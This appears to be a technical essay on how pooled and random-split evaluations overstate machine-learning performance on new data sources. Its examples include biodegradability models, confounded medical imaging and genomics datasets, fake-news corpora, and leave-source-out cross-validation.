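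Other groups' models show a similar pattern in the results that Körner and colleagues compiled. Lombardo and colleagues (2014) trained on 728 chemicals tested under 301 C. Sensitivity fell from 87 per cent on their internal test to 73 per cent on 874 chemicals from Cheng's compilation, while specificity rose from 77 to 84 per cent. Zhan and colleagues (2017) used Mansouri's data, and their sensitivity fell from 86 to 80 per cent while specificity rose from 82 to 86 per cent. These results make it less likely that the pattern was peculiar to Mansouri's models, but they are not independent confirmations, because the external chemicals came largely from the same compilation.

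The steady specificity may also mask a lower value on one of the two external sources. The external error is an average over both, and the Canadian source contains no positives. The majority vote misclassified about 43 of the 479 external negatives. Suppose it got all 206 Canadian chemicals right, which is plausible if very persistent chemicals are easy to recognise. All 43 mistakes would then fall on Cheng's 273 negatives. On Cheng's chemicals alone, specificity would be 84 per cent and the balanced error would be 20 per cent instead of 17.

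### Pooling the three sources

Goh and colleagues wanted to know whether a neural network could predict biodegradability from so few labels. Their best design used two networks. The first took an 80-by-80-pixel picture of the molecule, and they had already trained it on 500,000 compounds using chemical rules in place of laboratory labels. They fed its output into the second network together with molecular descriptors, which are numbers calculated from the structure, such as the count of nitrogen atoms.

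They recombined Mansouri's 218 test chemicals with the other 837, used all 1,055 for five-fold cross-validation, and tested on the 670 external chemicals. This gave them more training data but no same-source test. Their only same-source figure was the validation error, which they had also used to decide when to stop training and to choose among 20 network sizes. A validation error used this way is usually too low. In Mansouri's majority vote, for instance, the error rose by 6 points from cross-validation to the external set, and 2 of those points had already appeared in the same-source test.

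With the 41 descriptors that Mansouri and colleagues had selected, the best design had a validation error of 10.3 per cent and a test error of 14.0 per cent. With about 1,400 descriptors, the test error fell to 13.3 per cent. These are balanced errors, although the formula in the paper contains a sign slip. It reads

Er = 1 − (Sp − Sn)/2,

where Sp is specificity and Sn is sensitivity. The minus sign inside the brackets should be a plus. As printed, the formula gives a perfect model an error of 1 and can never give less than 0.5, so Goh and colleagues must have calculated their results with the correct version.

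They suspected that the difference in origin was raising the test error. To check, they pooled all 1,725 chemicals and drew a random 40 per cent as a new test set. The published counts imply roughly this composition:

| Source | Original training and validation | Original test | Re-mixed training and validation | Re-mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese database | 1,055 | 0 | 633 | 422 |
| Cheng's compilation | 0 | 464 | 278 | 186 |
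| Canadian list | 0 | 206 | 124 | 82 |
| Total | 1,055 | 670 | 1,035 | 690 |
| Share biodegradable | 34% | 29% | 32% | 32% |

After re-mixing, the best model's test error fell from 13.3 to 11.4 per cent, but the validation error did not systematically improve. Goh and colleagues concluded that they could attribute the drop in test error to differences between the original datasets and to any systematic biases between databases or experiments.

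### How averaging could produce the fall

We test that conclusion with two calculations of our own, based on the published counts and errors. In the first, we work out how re-mixing would change the test error if the model's error on each source stayed the same.

The original test set contained no Japanese chemicals, while the re-mixed one is about 61 per cent Japanese. Suppose the model's error is 10.3 per cent on Japanese chemicals and 13.3 per cent on external ones, both before and after re-mixing. The expected error on the new test set is then

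0.61 × 10.3 + 0.39 × 13.3 = 11.5 per cent.

Goh and colleagues measured 11.4. The whole fall could therefore have occurred without the model improving on any source, because the new test set contains many chemicals of the kind it already handled better.

The 10.3 per cent should be used with care because it is the validation error of the version with 41 descriptors, whereas the 13.3 per cent belongs to the version with 1,400. A Japanese error of 10.2 per cent would reproduce the measured test error of 11.4 per cent exactly. At 9 per cent the expected test error would be 10.7, and at 12 per cent it would be 12.5. Any Japanese error below 13.3 per cent would produce some fall. Because validation errors tend to be too low, the true Japanese error may well be nearer 12 per cent. Averaging would then account for 0.8 of the 1.9 points, and something else would have to explain the rest.

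Averaging the sources' balanced errors is also only approximate, because each class needs its own weights. The Japanese database supplies 65 per cent of the biodegradable chemicals in the pool and 59 per cent of the others. If sensitivity differs between the sources by 6 points, as it did for Mansouri's majority vote, using the exact weights changes the result by only about 0.1 points.

The validation result is compatible with this account. Re-mixing also put external chemicals into the validation folds, so averaging alone would raise the validation error slightly, from 10.3 to about 11.5 per cent. A real gain on the external chemicals would offset part of that rise. "No systematic improvement" could describe either outcome, so it does not show whether there was a real gain.

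### How much of the fall could be chance

The second calculation treats the two test sets as independent samples. The standard error of a balanced error is

½ √[Sn(1 − Sn)/n₊ + Sp(1 − Sp)/n₋],

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. The original test set had 191 and 479. The re-mixed one would have had about 219 and 471. Goh and colleagues do not print the sensitivity and specificity behind these two errors, so the calculation assumes that each model made mistakes at the same rate in both classes. The standard errors are then about 1.5 and 1.3 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.3²), or about 2 points.

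The measured drop of 1.9 points is therefore about one standard error. If the two true errors were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in three. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of nearly 6.

The two test sets were not independent, because about 268 of the external chemicals would have ended up in both, and the two models probably made some of the same mistakes on them. If those mistakes had a moderate correlation of 0.5, the standard error would shrink to about 1.7 points, which changes little. Goh and colleagues would have needed about four times as many test chemicals to halve it. Repeating the random division would have been easier and would have averaged out the chance variation in the new split, but not in the choice of the 670 chemicals in the original test set.

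Goh and colleagues found lower test errors for several designs after re-mixing, but they tested all the designs on the same two sets of chemicals, so these results are not independent confirmations. If the second set was easier, whether through averaging or luck, all the designs would tend to improve together.

The same problem is more extreme in Cheng's own study, which tested its models on 27 chemicals with new laboratory results, only four of them biodegradable. The model that had previously done best identified one of the four and had a balanced accuracy of 54 per cent, while a consensus model got all 27 right. With only four biodegradable chemicals, each one misclassified adds 12.5 percentage points to the balanced error. Models can be hard to rank even on larger datasets. *Hybrid intelligence for environmental pollution* compares two kinds of neural network for predicting biodegradability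 and finds overlapping standard deviations, which make it difficult to call either one superior.

### What else re-mixing changed

Averaging and chance are enough to explain the result. However, re-mixing could also have lowered the error on the external chemicals, because it changed the training data as well as the test data.

Most obviously, the model could now learn from about 400 external chemicals, though what it learned might only partly carry over to other databases. For example, every Canadian chemical is a negative, so a model trained on 124 of them could learn to recognise the other 82 by whatever they have in common, even if that has nothing to do with biodegradation. The model also lost about 400 Japanese chemicals, which might have made it worse on that source.

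Random division also tends to split closely related molecules between the training and test sets. A database may hold a family of molecules that differ only in the number of chlorine atoms, and the fourth member is easy to predict for a model trained on the other three. In the original split, a family could be divided between training and test only if different databases held different members. After re-mixing, families within Cheng's compilation or the Canadian list could also be divided.

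Class proportions changed least. The share of biodegradable chemicals fell from 34 to 32 per cent in the training set and rose from 29 to 32 per cent in the test set. Balanced error removes the direct effect of the test set change, and the training set change is probably too small to matter much.

A few extra runs would have separated most of these effects. For the first, which needs no new training, Goh and colleagues could have reported the re-mixed model's error separately for each source. Errors near 10 per cent on Japanese chemicals and 13 per cent on external ones would suggest averaging. A clearly lower external error would suggest that the new training data had helped, though with only 268 external test chemicals, one division would not give a precise answer.

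Next, they could have kept the 690 test chemicals fixed and trained two models of the same design, one on the 633 Japanese chemicals left in the training pool and the other on 633 drawn from all three sources. Both models would then have the same training size and test chemicals, so a consistent difference on the external chemicals over several repeats would come from the sources in the training data. Other designs extend this idea by comparing training on the same source as the test data, on other sources and on all sources.

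Grouping the chemicals by structural similarity and keeping each group entirely on one side of the split would show how much close relatives helped. If the external error rose back towards 13 per cent, the earlier gain would have depended largely on those relatives. Resampling the training data to 34 per cent positives would control for class proportions. Removing the Canadian chemicals from training, then from the test set, would show how much the result depended on a source whose chemicals all had the same label.

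### Retraining as new data arrive

Goh and colleagues advise developers with limited data to retrain their models periodically as new data become available, to improve generalisation and account for unknown biases. This is generally reasonable, because a model for users of several databases should normally learn from all of them, and new chemicals can fill gaps in a small training set.

However, their experiment is weak evidence for it. The re-mixed training pool was slightly smaller than the original, so the experiment mostly tested the effect of replacing data rather than adding it. They also cut the error on the original test set from 13.3 to 12.5 per cent without any new data, by averaging the predictions of five networks trained on different divisions of the Japanese chemicals. That is over two-fifths of the fall they saw after re-mixing.

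Retraining on Cheng's chemicals and the Canadian list also leaves no outside database to test on. A team can avoid much of this loss by testing the existing model on each new source before adding it to the training data. Over time, this produces a record of how the model did on each database before being trained on it.

Pooling more sources has not eliminated the gap between held-out and external accuracy. According to Körner and colleagues, Lunghini and colleagues (2020) combined several public databases with additional industry data to get 3,146 chemicals. Their consensus model had an accuracy of 81 per cent on a held-out 30 per cent of the pool and 75 per cent on 362 external chemicals taken from Cheng's and Mansouri's data. Körner and colleagues describe the 81 per cent as balanced accuracy in their text but as plain accuracy in their table, so the 6-point difference is only a rough guide.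 On the external chemicals, sensitivity was 65 per cent and specificity 85 per cent, so the model again missed many of the biodegradable ones.

*Persistence Assessment of Chemicals* (Fenner, Zahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger outside test, in which Karamertzanis and colleagues evaluated models on 2,684 chemicals registered under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation. Training sets had grown from about 250 chemicals to over 6,000 since the 1990s, and developers typically claimed balanced accuracies of 80 to 90 per cent. On the REACH chemicals, the models reached only about 75 per cent. One of the oldest models, BIOWIN6, did best overall. It is a logistic regression from the US Environmental Protection Agency's software, based on Japanese MITI results.

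Fenner and colleagues take this as a sign that expert-chosen descriptors help a model generalise. The evaluation did not retrain one model on progressively more data, so it does not show how more data would affect any particular model. Errors in the REACH labels also limit every model's score. Still, if pooling more data reliably improved performance on unfamiliar sources, the newer models would probably have overtaken BIOWIN6 by now.

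### How newer models are tested

The 2013 data are still used. *AlvaQSAR*, which describes a web platform for predicting chemical hazards, includes a biodegradability model derived from Mansouri's nearest-neighbour model. The public copy of the dataset, Milano Chemometrics and QSAR Research Group's *QSAR biodegradation* (2013), contains the 1,055 Japanese chemicals but not the 670 external ones, so anyone who splits it at random will measure error only on chemicals from the same source as the training data.

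In their 2026 review, Strotmann and colleagues still cite accuracies of 81 to 99 per cent for several widely used models, including BIOWIN6. Some of the gap between these figures and the REACH result comes from how people choose test chemicals, as Körner and colleagues show.

Körner and colleagues started from a dataset of 6,139 chemicals that Huang and Zhang published in 2022. They found 140 cases in which one chemical structure appeared under several registry numbers, so the same chemical could fall on both sides of a random split. Huang and Zhang had reported a balanced accuracy of up to 87.6 per cent. When Körner and colleagues trained the same kind of model and tested it on five folds of cleaned data, they got 80.6 per cent. They could not fully explain the difference but thought it was probably due to the test sets.

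To remove doubtful labels, they then set aside every chemical for which either BIOWIN6 or its sister model BIOWIN5 disagreed with the laboratory result. This removed 1,321 of the 5,185 chemicals left after cleaning, though they later restored 507 of these to the training data based on a third model's predictions. Models trained on the resulting dataset had a balanced accuracy of 79.4 per cent on test chemicals drawn before the filtering and 94.2 per cent on chemicals that had passed it. The choice of test chemicals made a difference of almost 15 points, several times the effect that Goh and colleagues were trying to explain.

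Körner and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy mainly reflects wrong labels in the unfiltered test sets. They have some evidence for this. Among 707 chemicals with more than one result, 26 per cent had contradictory labels, and the chemicals their filter removed resembled the rest in molecular weight, halogen content and structure. They acknowledge that the filter might also have removed chemicals that are hard to predict.

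The filter used other models' predictions to decide which labels to trust. BIOWIN5 and BIOWIN6 would each score 100 per cent on the filtered test chemicals, because the filter had removed every chemical they got wrong. The new model's score of 94.2 per cent on this set therefore partly measures its agreement with those two models, and cannot show that it is better than either. Karamertzanis and colleagues included Körner's model in their REACH evaluation, where no model exceeded a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent. Retesting a random sample of the removed chemicals in the laboratory would be a fairer way to find out how many labels were wrong.

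For a newer dataset, Ochiai and colleagues gathered 8,921 samples under 13 OECD and European guidelines and applied each guideline's pass level. To get more data, they interpolated between measurements for chemicals measured on at least three different days. One chemical can then supply several closely related rows, so data expanded this way need to be split by chemical rather than by row.

Testing on a different kind of chemical is also becoming more common. *Predicting the biodegradability of active pharmaceutical ingredients* (2026) tests freely available models on drug ingredients, which matter to companies trying to design medicines that break down after use. It calls for better models, especially ones that can identify biodegradable ingredients.

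## When the source gives away the label

All the Canadian chemicals in the biodegradability pool are negatives. This is an example of confounding, an association between source and label in the collected data. Confounding can make the error measured on a pooled split far too low.

Confounding can occur when sources contribute different proportions of each class, for instance because one hospital treats sick patients and another screens healthy people. If one hospital's scanner also prints lettering in the corner of each image, the lettering predicts the label in the training set, and a model can use it as a shortcut. Re-mixing the sources across the training and test sets preserves that association in both, so the shortcut also works on the test set, but it stops working at a hospital whose images lack the lettering.

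### Accuracy from the source alone

Suppose a model can tell which source an item came from and nothing else. It must then give one answer for every item from that source. If it answers y for source s, it is right on a share P(y|s) of the items, so its best answer is the more common label. Averaging over the sources, each weighted by its share P(s) of the pool, gives

accuracy from source alone = Σ_s P(s) × max_y P(y|s).

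Suppose hospitals A and B each supply half the pooled data, and 90 per cent of patients are positive at A and 10 per cent at B. A model that predicts positive for everyone at A and negative for everyone at B would have an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 90 per cent on a pooled split. Half of all the patients are positive, so predicting the same label for everyone would be only 50 per cent accurate.

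If we then test the model at hospital C, where half the patients are positive and the images carry neither A's nor B's signature, its accuracy is 50 per cent because its predictions are unrelated to the patients' condition. Accuracy is also 50 per cent if all of C's images resemble A's, because the model then labels every patient positive and is right about half of them. It would fall below 50 per cent only if the images of C's healthy patients looked like A's and those of its sick patients looked like B's.

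The 90 per cent figure is a correct estimate for more patients from the same mixture of A and B, but it is useless to a doctor at either hospital. The model has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 0 within A, and the reverse within B, so its balanced error is 50 per cent at each. Calculating balanced error separately for each source would therefore reveal this failure without any data from C.

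The formula misses some confounding when every source has the same majority label. Negatives outnumber positives in all three biodegradability sources, so predicting from source alone gives an accuracy of 68 per cent, the same as always answering "no". Balanced accuracy, which is one minus balanced error, detects more of the confounding. A source s adds P(s|positive) to the model's sensitivity if the model predicts positive for it, and P(s|negative) to the specificity if the model predicts negative. The best balanced accuracy from source alone is therefore ½ Σ_s max_y P(s|y). This is 90 per cent for the two hospitals and 59 per cent for the biodegradability pool, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

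Source can also inflate a ranking score such as the AUC (the c-statistic when there are two classes). *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes a trivial model that ranked X-rays from two American hospital systems only by how common pneumonia was in each system, and had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A neural network trained on X-rays from both systems reached 0.931 on that set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems, and 0.815 at a third. The pooled figure was higher than both within-system figures because it also includes pairs of patients from different systems, which a model can often rank correctly by recognising the system.

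### When a real signal competes with the source

Most datasets also contain some genuine signal. Suppose a finding on lung X-rays agrees with the true label 80 per cent of the time at any hospital. A model that uses only this finding is 80 per cent accurate both on the pooled data from A and B and at the new hospital, C. A model that uses only the hospital's signature is 90 per cent accurate on the pooled data but 50 per cent accurate at C. Anyone who chooses between them by pooled error will pick the second model, which is 30 percentage points less accurate at C.

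Letting the model use both kinds of information does not solve the problem. For a patient at A, the signature alone puts the odds of disease at 9 to 1. A negative finding divides those odds by 4, which leaves 9 to 4, so the best answer is still "positive". The most accurate rule on the pool therefore ignores the finding altogether. The finding would have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to change any answer. More training data from A and B would only help the algorithm to settle on this rule. (A model that outputs probabilities can still use the finding to rank patients within a hospital, so its AUC there may be respectable even when its yes-or-no answers are worthless.)

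### A simulation with four levels of confounding

In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) measured the size of the problem in simulated genomic data. Gene activity readings vary somewhat with the technician, the chemicals and the time of day. Genomics researchers call these differences batch effects, and they can arise within one laboratory or between several.

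Soneson and colleagues drew random samples from real gene-expression data from a colon cancer trial. They split the samples at random into two equal groups, which could stand for patients and healthy volunteers. Because the split was random, no gene truly distinguished the groups. They then altered the readings of some genes to imitate processing in two batches. In separate simulations, they also changed some genes in one group to create a real signal.

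The study compared four levels of confounding between group and batch. With no confounding, each batch contained the two groups in equal proportions. At the intermediate and strong levels, each group was increasingly concentrated in one batch. With full confounding, one batch contained all of the first group and the other all of the second. Ten datasets were simulated for each setting.

On each dataset they trained random forests, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and penalised logistic regression. They chose genes either with the Wilcoxon test, which examines one gene at a time, or with the lasso, a regression that considers all the genes together and discards most of them. They measured error with nested cross-validation, in which an outer loop held back one fold for testing and an inner loop cross-validated again on the remaining data to choose the number of genes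 and the classifier's settings. They selected genes and scaled the readings using training folds only. This avoids the usual leaks from test to training data, so any large bias had to come from the dataset itself. They then trained a classifier on the whole dataset and tested it on external samples with balanced groups and no batch effect.

With no real signal, the external error stayed near 50 per cent at every level of confounding, as expected. The cross-validation followed a careful, standard procedure, and its error was also about right when there was no confounding. But that error fell as confounding increased and reached 0 when confounding was full, even though the classifiers were still no better than chance. All four types of classifier behaved similarly. As confounding increased, the classifiers used more of the genes that differed between batches, and this happened fastest with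 the Wilcoxon test.

At the intermediate level of confounding, cross-validation was biased when no genes truly differed between the groups, but had no discernible bias when some did. This fits the lung finding example, since a shortcut does little harm if a genuine feature predicts the label better. When confounding was low, the lasso mostly chose genes that truly differed, while the Wilcoxon test also chose many batch-related genes and led to worse classifiers.

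The table compares the cross-validated error with the external error. "Corrected" means that Soneson and colleagues first tried to remove the batch effect.

| Confounding | No real signal | No real signal, corrected | Real signal | Real signal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Close | Close | Close | Close |
| Intermediate | Too low | Too low | Close | Close |
| Strong | Too low | Too low | Too low | Too low |
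| Full | 0 instead of about 50% | Often far too high | Too low | Too high |

*Empirical evaluation of data normalization methods for molecular classification* supports the main finding with simulations that resampled a different kind of data, a pair of microRNA datasets measured on the same samples. When differences in handling were confounded with the classes, cross-validation again gave biased estimates of accuracy. Normalising the data tended to improve the classifiers on independent test data, but the estimate of a classifier's error can still be unreliable even when the classifier itself has improved.

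### Why correcting the whole dataset can fail

Soneson and colleagues used ComBat, a popular correction method that estimates each gene's average and spread in each batch, then adjusts the readings so that these match across batches. They applied it to the whole training dataset before dividing it into folds, because researchers often harmonise merged datasets as a first step. Under partial confounding, they also gave ComBat the group labels and set it to preserve differences between the groups. ComBat could then preserve part of the batch effect as if it were a group difference.

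Suppose batch 1 contains 18 patients and 2 controls, and batch 2 contains 2 patients and 18 controls. To separate the batch offset from the group difference, the method must compare patients with patients and controls with controls across the batches. Each comparison has only two samples on one side. If a gene's readings have a standard deviation of 1, each comparison has a variance of 1/18 + 1/2 = 0.56, and their average has a standard error of √(0.56/2) = 0.53.

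After the correction, each gene therefore keeps an offset, typically of about half a standard deviation. These offsets still correlate with the labels, because 90 per cent of the patients are in batch 1. A classifier can combine the offsets from many genes to identify the batch. The offsets are also present in the test folds, since the correction covered the whole dataset and used the test samples' labels. The cross-validated error is therefore too low, and the advantage disappears on new samples. ComBat uses a more sophisticated method to estimate its adjustments, so the numbers would differ, but it has the same shortage of comparable samples.

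The bias reverses when batch and group coincide completely. ComBat then cannot preserve group differences while removing batch differences, because making the batch averages equal also makes the group averages equal. Suppose that, after correction, ten patients and ten controls both average 0 for some gene. If the eight patients in the training set average +0.1, the two held out must average −0.4. If the eight controls in the training set average −0.1, the two held out must average +0.4. A classifier trained on these sixteen samples learns that higher readings indicate a patient, so it tends to misclassify the four held out. When there is no real signal, its cross-validated error therefore rises above 50 per cent, although its error on new samples is still 50 per cent.

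When confounding was mild and there was a real signal, correcting for batch effects produced better classifiers that used more of the truly different genes. But Soneson and colleagues concluded that correction does not make a cross-validated error more reliable and cannot make up for a badly designed experiment. Their external samples had no batch effect, whereas samples from a real new laboratory would have one, so their external errors may be lower than a user would get.

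### One source for each diagnosis

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays using positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so source and label were fully confounded. A network could reach 100 per cent accuracy on such data by identifying only the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, called this "near worst-case confounding" and rebuilt such a dataset to study it.

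The first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The second contained 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other one. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more.

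DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features the networks used. Some were outside the lungs, such as the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the collections. When the researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, the network's output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Simpler models did no better on the outside data. The gap also remained when the researchers counted an outside image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling was probably not the main cause.

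Both classes in the Spanish dataset came from one region, but the problem remained because each class still had its own collection, from different hospitals and periods. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* found a similar problem with other combinations of COVID-19 X-rays. In one, the AUC was 1.00 on sources seen in training and 0.38 on unseen ones. An AUC below 0.5 suggests that the signature tended to indicate the wrong class on the new sources. When both classes came from the same hospital system, the AUC was 0.96 on seen sources and 0.63 on unseen ones.

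Some shortcuts can also work at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in outside images as well as in familiar ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could gain accuracy in both by recognising men. The external AUCs of 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore still overstate how well the networks detected the disease itself.

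According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution supply both positive and negative cases. The formula shows why this helps. If every source has the same class proportions, predicting the label from the source alone is no more accurate than always choosing the more common label.

How people assemble a dataset can also affect whether image quality gives away the label. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested whether sharpness or contrast revealed the diagnosis in four COVID-19 image collections. Both did in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but neither did in the three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts.

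### File properties in children's X-rays

A dataset can be confounded even when its users think of it as a single source. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, 2026) studied a popular set of children's chest X-rays released by Kermany and colleagues in 2018. It contains 5,216 training images, 16 validation images and 624 official test images, each labelled normal or pneumonia. Vangala and colleagues removed exact duplicates and divided the training images by patient, using 4,420 for training and 770 for validation. They kept the remaining 618 test images separate.

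They then trained a classifier using only properties of each image file, such as its dimensions, size in bytes and compression settings, without the X-ray itself. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation on the training images, but 0.496 on the official test set, which is no better than chance. The normal and pneumonia images in the training set evidently differed in how they were stored or processed, and that difference did not carry over to the test set.

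Vangala and colleagues also tested whether the official test images resembled the training images. They ran every image through a standard pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on the output to tell which set each image came from. The balanced errors in the table are calculated from the distance they report, d = 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's balanced error.

| Comparison | AUC | Balanced error |
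|---|---|---|
| Training and official test sets, all images | 0.697 | – |
| Training and official test sets, normal images | 0.898 | 19% |
| Training and official test sets, pneumonia images | 0.664 | 40% |
| Their own training and validation sets | 0.542 | 47% |
| All images, with the set names shuffled | 0.503 | – |

The two sets clearly differ, especially in their normal images, which the diagnostic networks also misclassified most often. On the official test set, eight pretrained networks correctly identified 96 to over 99 per cent of pneumonia cases but only 56 to 67 per cent of normal ones. The released records do not show what caused the difference. Near-duplicates are an unlikely explanation, because no test image had a close match in the training set by the study's main criterion.

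### Thresholds, calibration and pooled scores

A network of this kind outputs a probability of pneumonia, which counts as a positive if it is above a chosen threshold. Vangala and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity on their validation images. This raised balanced accuracy on the official test set by an average of 0.090 compared with the default threshold of 0.5. Using the test labels to choose the threshold would have added another 0.083, but a fair evaluation does not allow this.

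Most of that second gain was available without test labels. Setting the threshold so that the share of test images called pneumonia matched an assumed prevalence raised the average balanced accuracy from 0.787 to 0.863. The best threshold for the test labels gave 0.870. The networks therefore ranked the images much better than their yes-or-no answers suggested. However, this method needs a reliable outside estimate of how common the disease is, which a new hospital may not have.

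Calibration transferred no better from the validation images to the official test set. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Vangala and colleagues rescaled each network's confidence to fit the validation images, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the test set fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it grew in 9 of 26 runs. Reporting that a model "was calibrated" therefore means little unless the developers say which data they used.

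They argue that evaluation choices like these matter more than the choice of network, citing a spread in AUC of 0.026 among the eight pretrained networks. But the scores in their results table run from 0.893 to 0.974, a spread of 0.081. The effect of the threshold, 0.090, is still larger than the spread in balanced accuracy, 0.060. Retraining the whole network instead of only its last layer changed AUC by 0.044, which is less than the corrected spread.

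Other teams have published higher scores after pooling all the images. According to Vangala and colleagues, Stephen and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.937 on a new random split in 2019, and Kundu and colleagues reported 0.988 in pooled cross-validation in 2021. On the official test set, the network with the highest AUC in the 2026 study had an accuracy of 0.858 and a balanced accuracy of 0.811. The teams used different networks, training and thresholds, so the split may account for only part of the gap.

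The official test images make up only about 11 per cent of the combined data. If the file-only classifier still scored 0.496 on those images and 0.992 on the rest, its score on a random split of the pooled data would be roughly 0.89 × 0.992 + 0.11 × 0.496 = 0.94. A classifier with no information about the lungs could therefore appear to be a good diagnostic tool.

This does not prove that any published network used the file differences. Networks receive the image's pixels, which may retain traces of how the file was stored. They also reached AUCs of up to 0.974 on the official test set, where the file properties were useless, so they had clearly learned something else that carried over. Vangala and colleagues studied only one dataset and had no images from another hospital, so even the lower scores do not show how the networks would perform elsewhere.

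### True and false news from different publishers

Text can reveal its source just as easily. Many researchers train fake-news detectors on the ISOT collection, which contains 21,417 true articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 false ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. No publisher appears in both classes, so a model can label the articles by detecting Reuters' style, without assessing whether they are true.

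In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited the collection and found that a classifier given only each article's subject category achieved a perfect F1 score of 1.000, because true and false articles use entirely different categories. The F1 score combines the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct with the share of fake articles found. The agency's name appears in 99.21 per cent of the true articles and 0.04 per cent of the false ones. Because the collection also contains many duplicates, an ordinary random split left 19 per cent of test articles with an exact copy in the training set.

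Removing these giveaways made little difference. A simple word-count model scored 0.994 on the articles' text alone, and 0.981 after Verma deleted the agency's name and the duplicates. It scored 0.933 with just 543 training articles, and 0.926 with the full training set after Verma removed the 1,000 most informative words. The remaining clues were spread through the publishers' writing habits, so deleting a short list of words would not remove them. Weekday names and the word "said" pointed to true articles, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to false ones.

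Verma next trained models on some subject categories and tested them on others. The best word-count model's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but much of this was because fake articles made up only 12 per cent of the new test set, compared with 46 per cent before. Restoring the original proportions raised the score to 0.943. All the true articles still came from Reuters, which probably helped the model.

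DistilBERT, a larger pretrained language model, did better than the word-count model on the random split and much worse on the new categories. Its F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.259 because it labelled nearly every article fake. A better threshold could have raised this to 0.80, so the model retained some ability to rank the articles. Its validation F1 of 0.9995 did not reveal the problem because the validation articles came from the training categories. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave similar results. A split by date also failed to reveal the problem, presumably because the publishers' styles changed little over the period.

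Finally, Verma took models trained on ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. The models' AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as calling every statement true. The statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the ISOT articles, so the change in length may explain part of the failure.

In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) tried full-length articles instead. A language model trained on ISOT was 100 per cent accurate on held-out ISOT articles but 50 per cent accurate on another collection, WELFake. This suggests that length was not the whole problem, but the result needs checking because Haroon also reports an F1 of 0.25, averaged over the two classes, and a model with 50 per cent accuracy cannot score below 0.33 on that measure.

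More articles from the same publishers would not solve the problem, because they would repeat the same association. Verma instead suggests collecting true and false articles from the same outlet, for example by using stories it later retracted or corrected.

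## How far pooled cross-validation misjudges performance on a new source

After the words that identified the publisher were deleted from the Reuters articles, a model could still recognise the publisher in many other ways. With leave-source-out cross-validation, a researcher does not have to find every such clue. Comparisons on brain scans, electrocardiograms and text show that ordinary k-fold cross-validation usually overestimates a model's performance on a new source. The overestimate ranges from a few points to all of the model's apparent skill.

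### The two procedures

| Step | k-fold cross-validation | Leave-source-out cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shuffle the pooled items and divide them into k equal folds | Make each source a fold, so that K sources give K folds |
| 2 | Train on k − 1 folds, which normally contain every source | Train on K − 1 sources |
| 3 | Measure the error on the remaining fold | Measure the error on the remaining source |
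| 4 | Repeat until every fold has served as the test set | Repeat until every source has served as the test set |
| 5 | Average the k errors | Average the K errors |
| 6 | Train the final model on all the data | Train the final model on all the data |
| Target population | New items from the same mixture of sources | Items from a source that is not in the data |

Scaling the inputs and selecting features belong in step 2, because otherwise the left-out source influences the model.

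The average in step 5 can weight sources equally or items equally. If a model has an error of 10 per cent on a source with 900 items and 30 per cent on one with 100, the average is 20 per cent when sources are weighted equally and 12 per cent when items are. Weighting sources equally suits a hospital that wants to know what to expect from a model built elsewhere, while weighting items equally suits a health service that will use the model at many new hospitals and cares about the average patient, provided that the large hospitals in the data resemble the large ones it runs.

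Researchers can't calculate an AUC or a balanced error on a source with only one class, such as a hospital that supplied only healthy people, so they have to combine its predictions with those from other rounds. The combined predictions come from different models, whose scores may not be on quite the same scale.

### When source-level folds are unbiased

Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, worked out what each procedure estimates. In their model, each source k has its own parameters β_k, which are an independent draw from one unknown distribution. The items in that source are then draws from a distribution that depends on β_k. The quantity of interest is the out-of-source error,

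E[L(y, f_D(x))],

where f_D is the model trained on K sources and (x, y) is an item from a newly drawn source.

Because all the sources are drawn from the same population, each round of leave-source-out cross-validation has the same expected error, which is that of a model trained on K − 1 sources and tested on a new one. The average over the rounds is therefore an unbiased estimate of that error. The final model is trained on all K sources, so if more sources help, the estimate is slightly pessimistic for that model. The same reasoning shows that k-fold cross-validation estimates the error on items from sources already in the training data.

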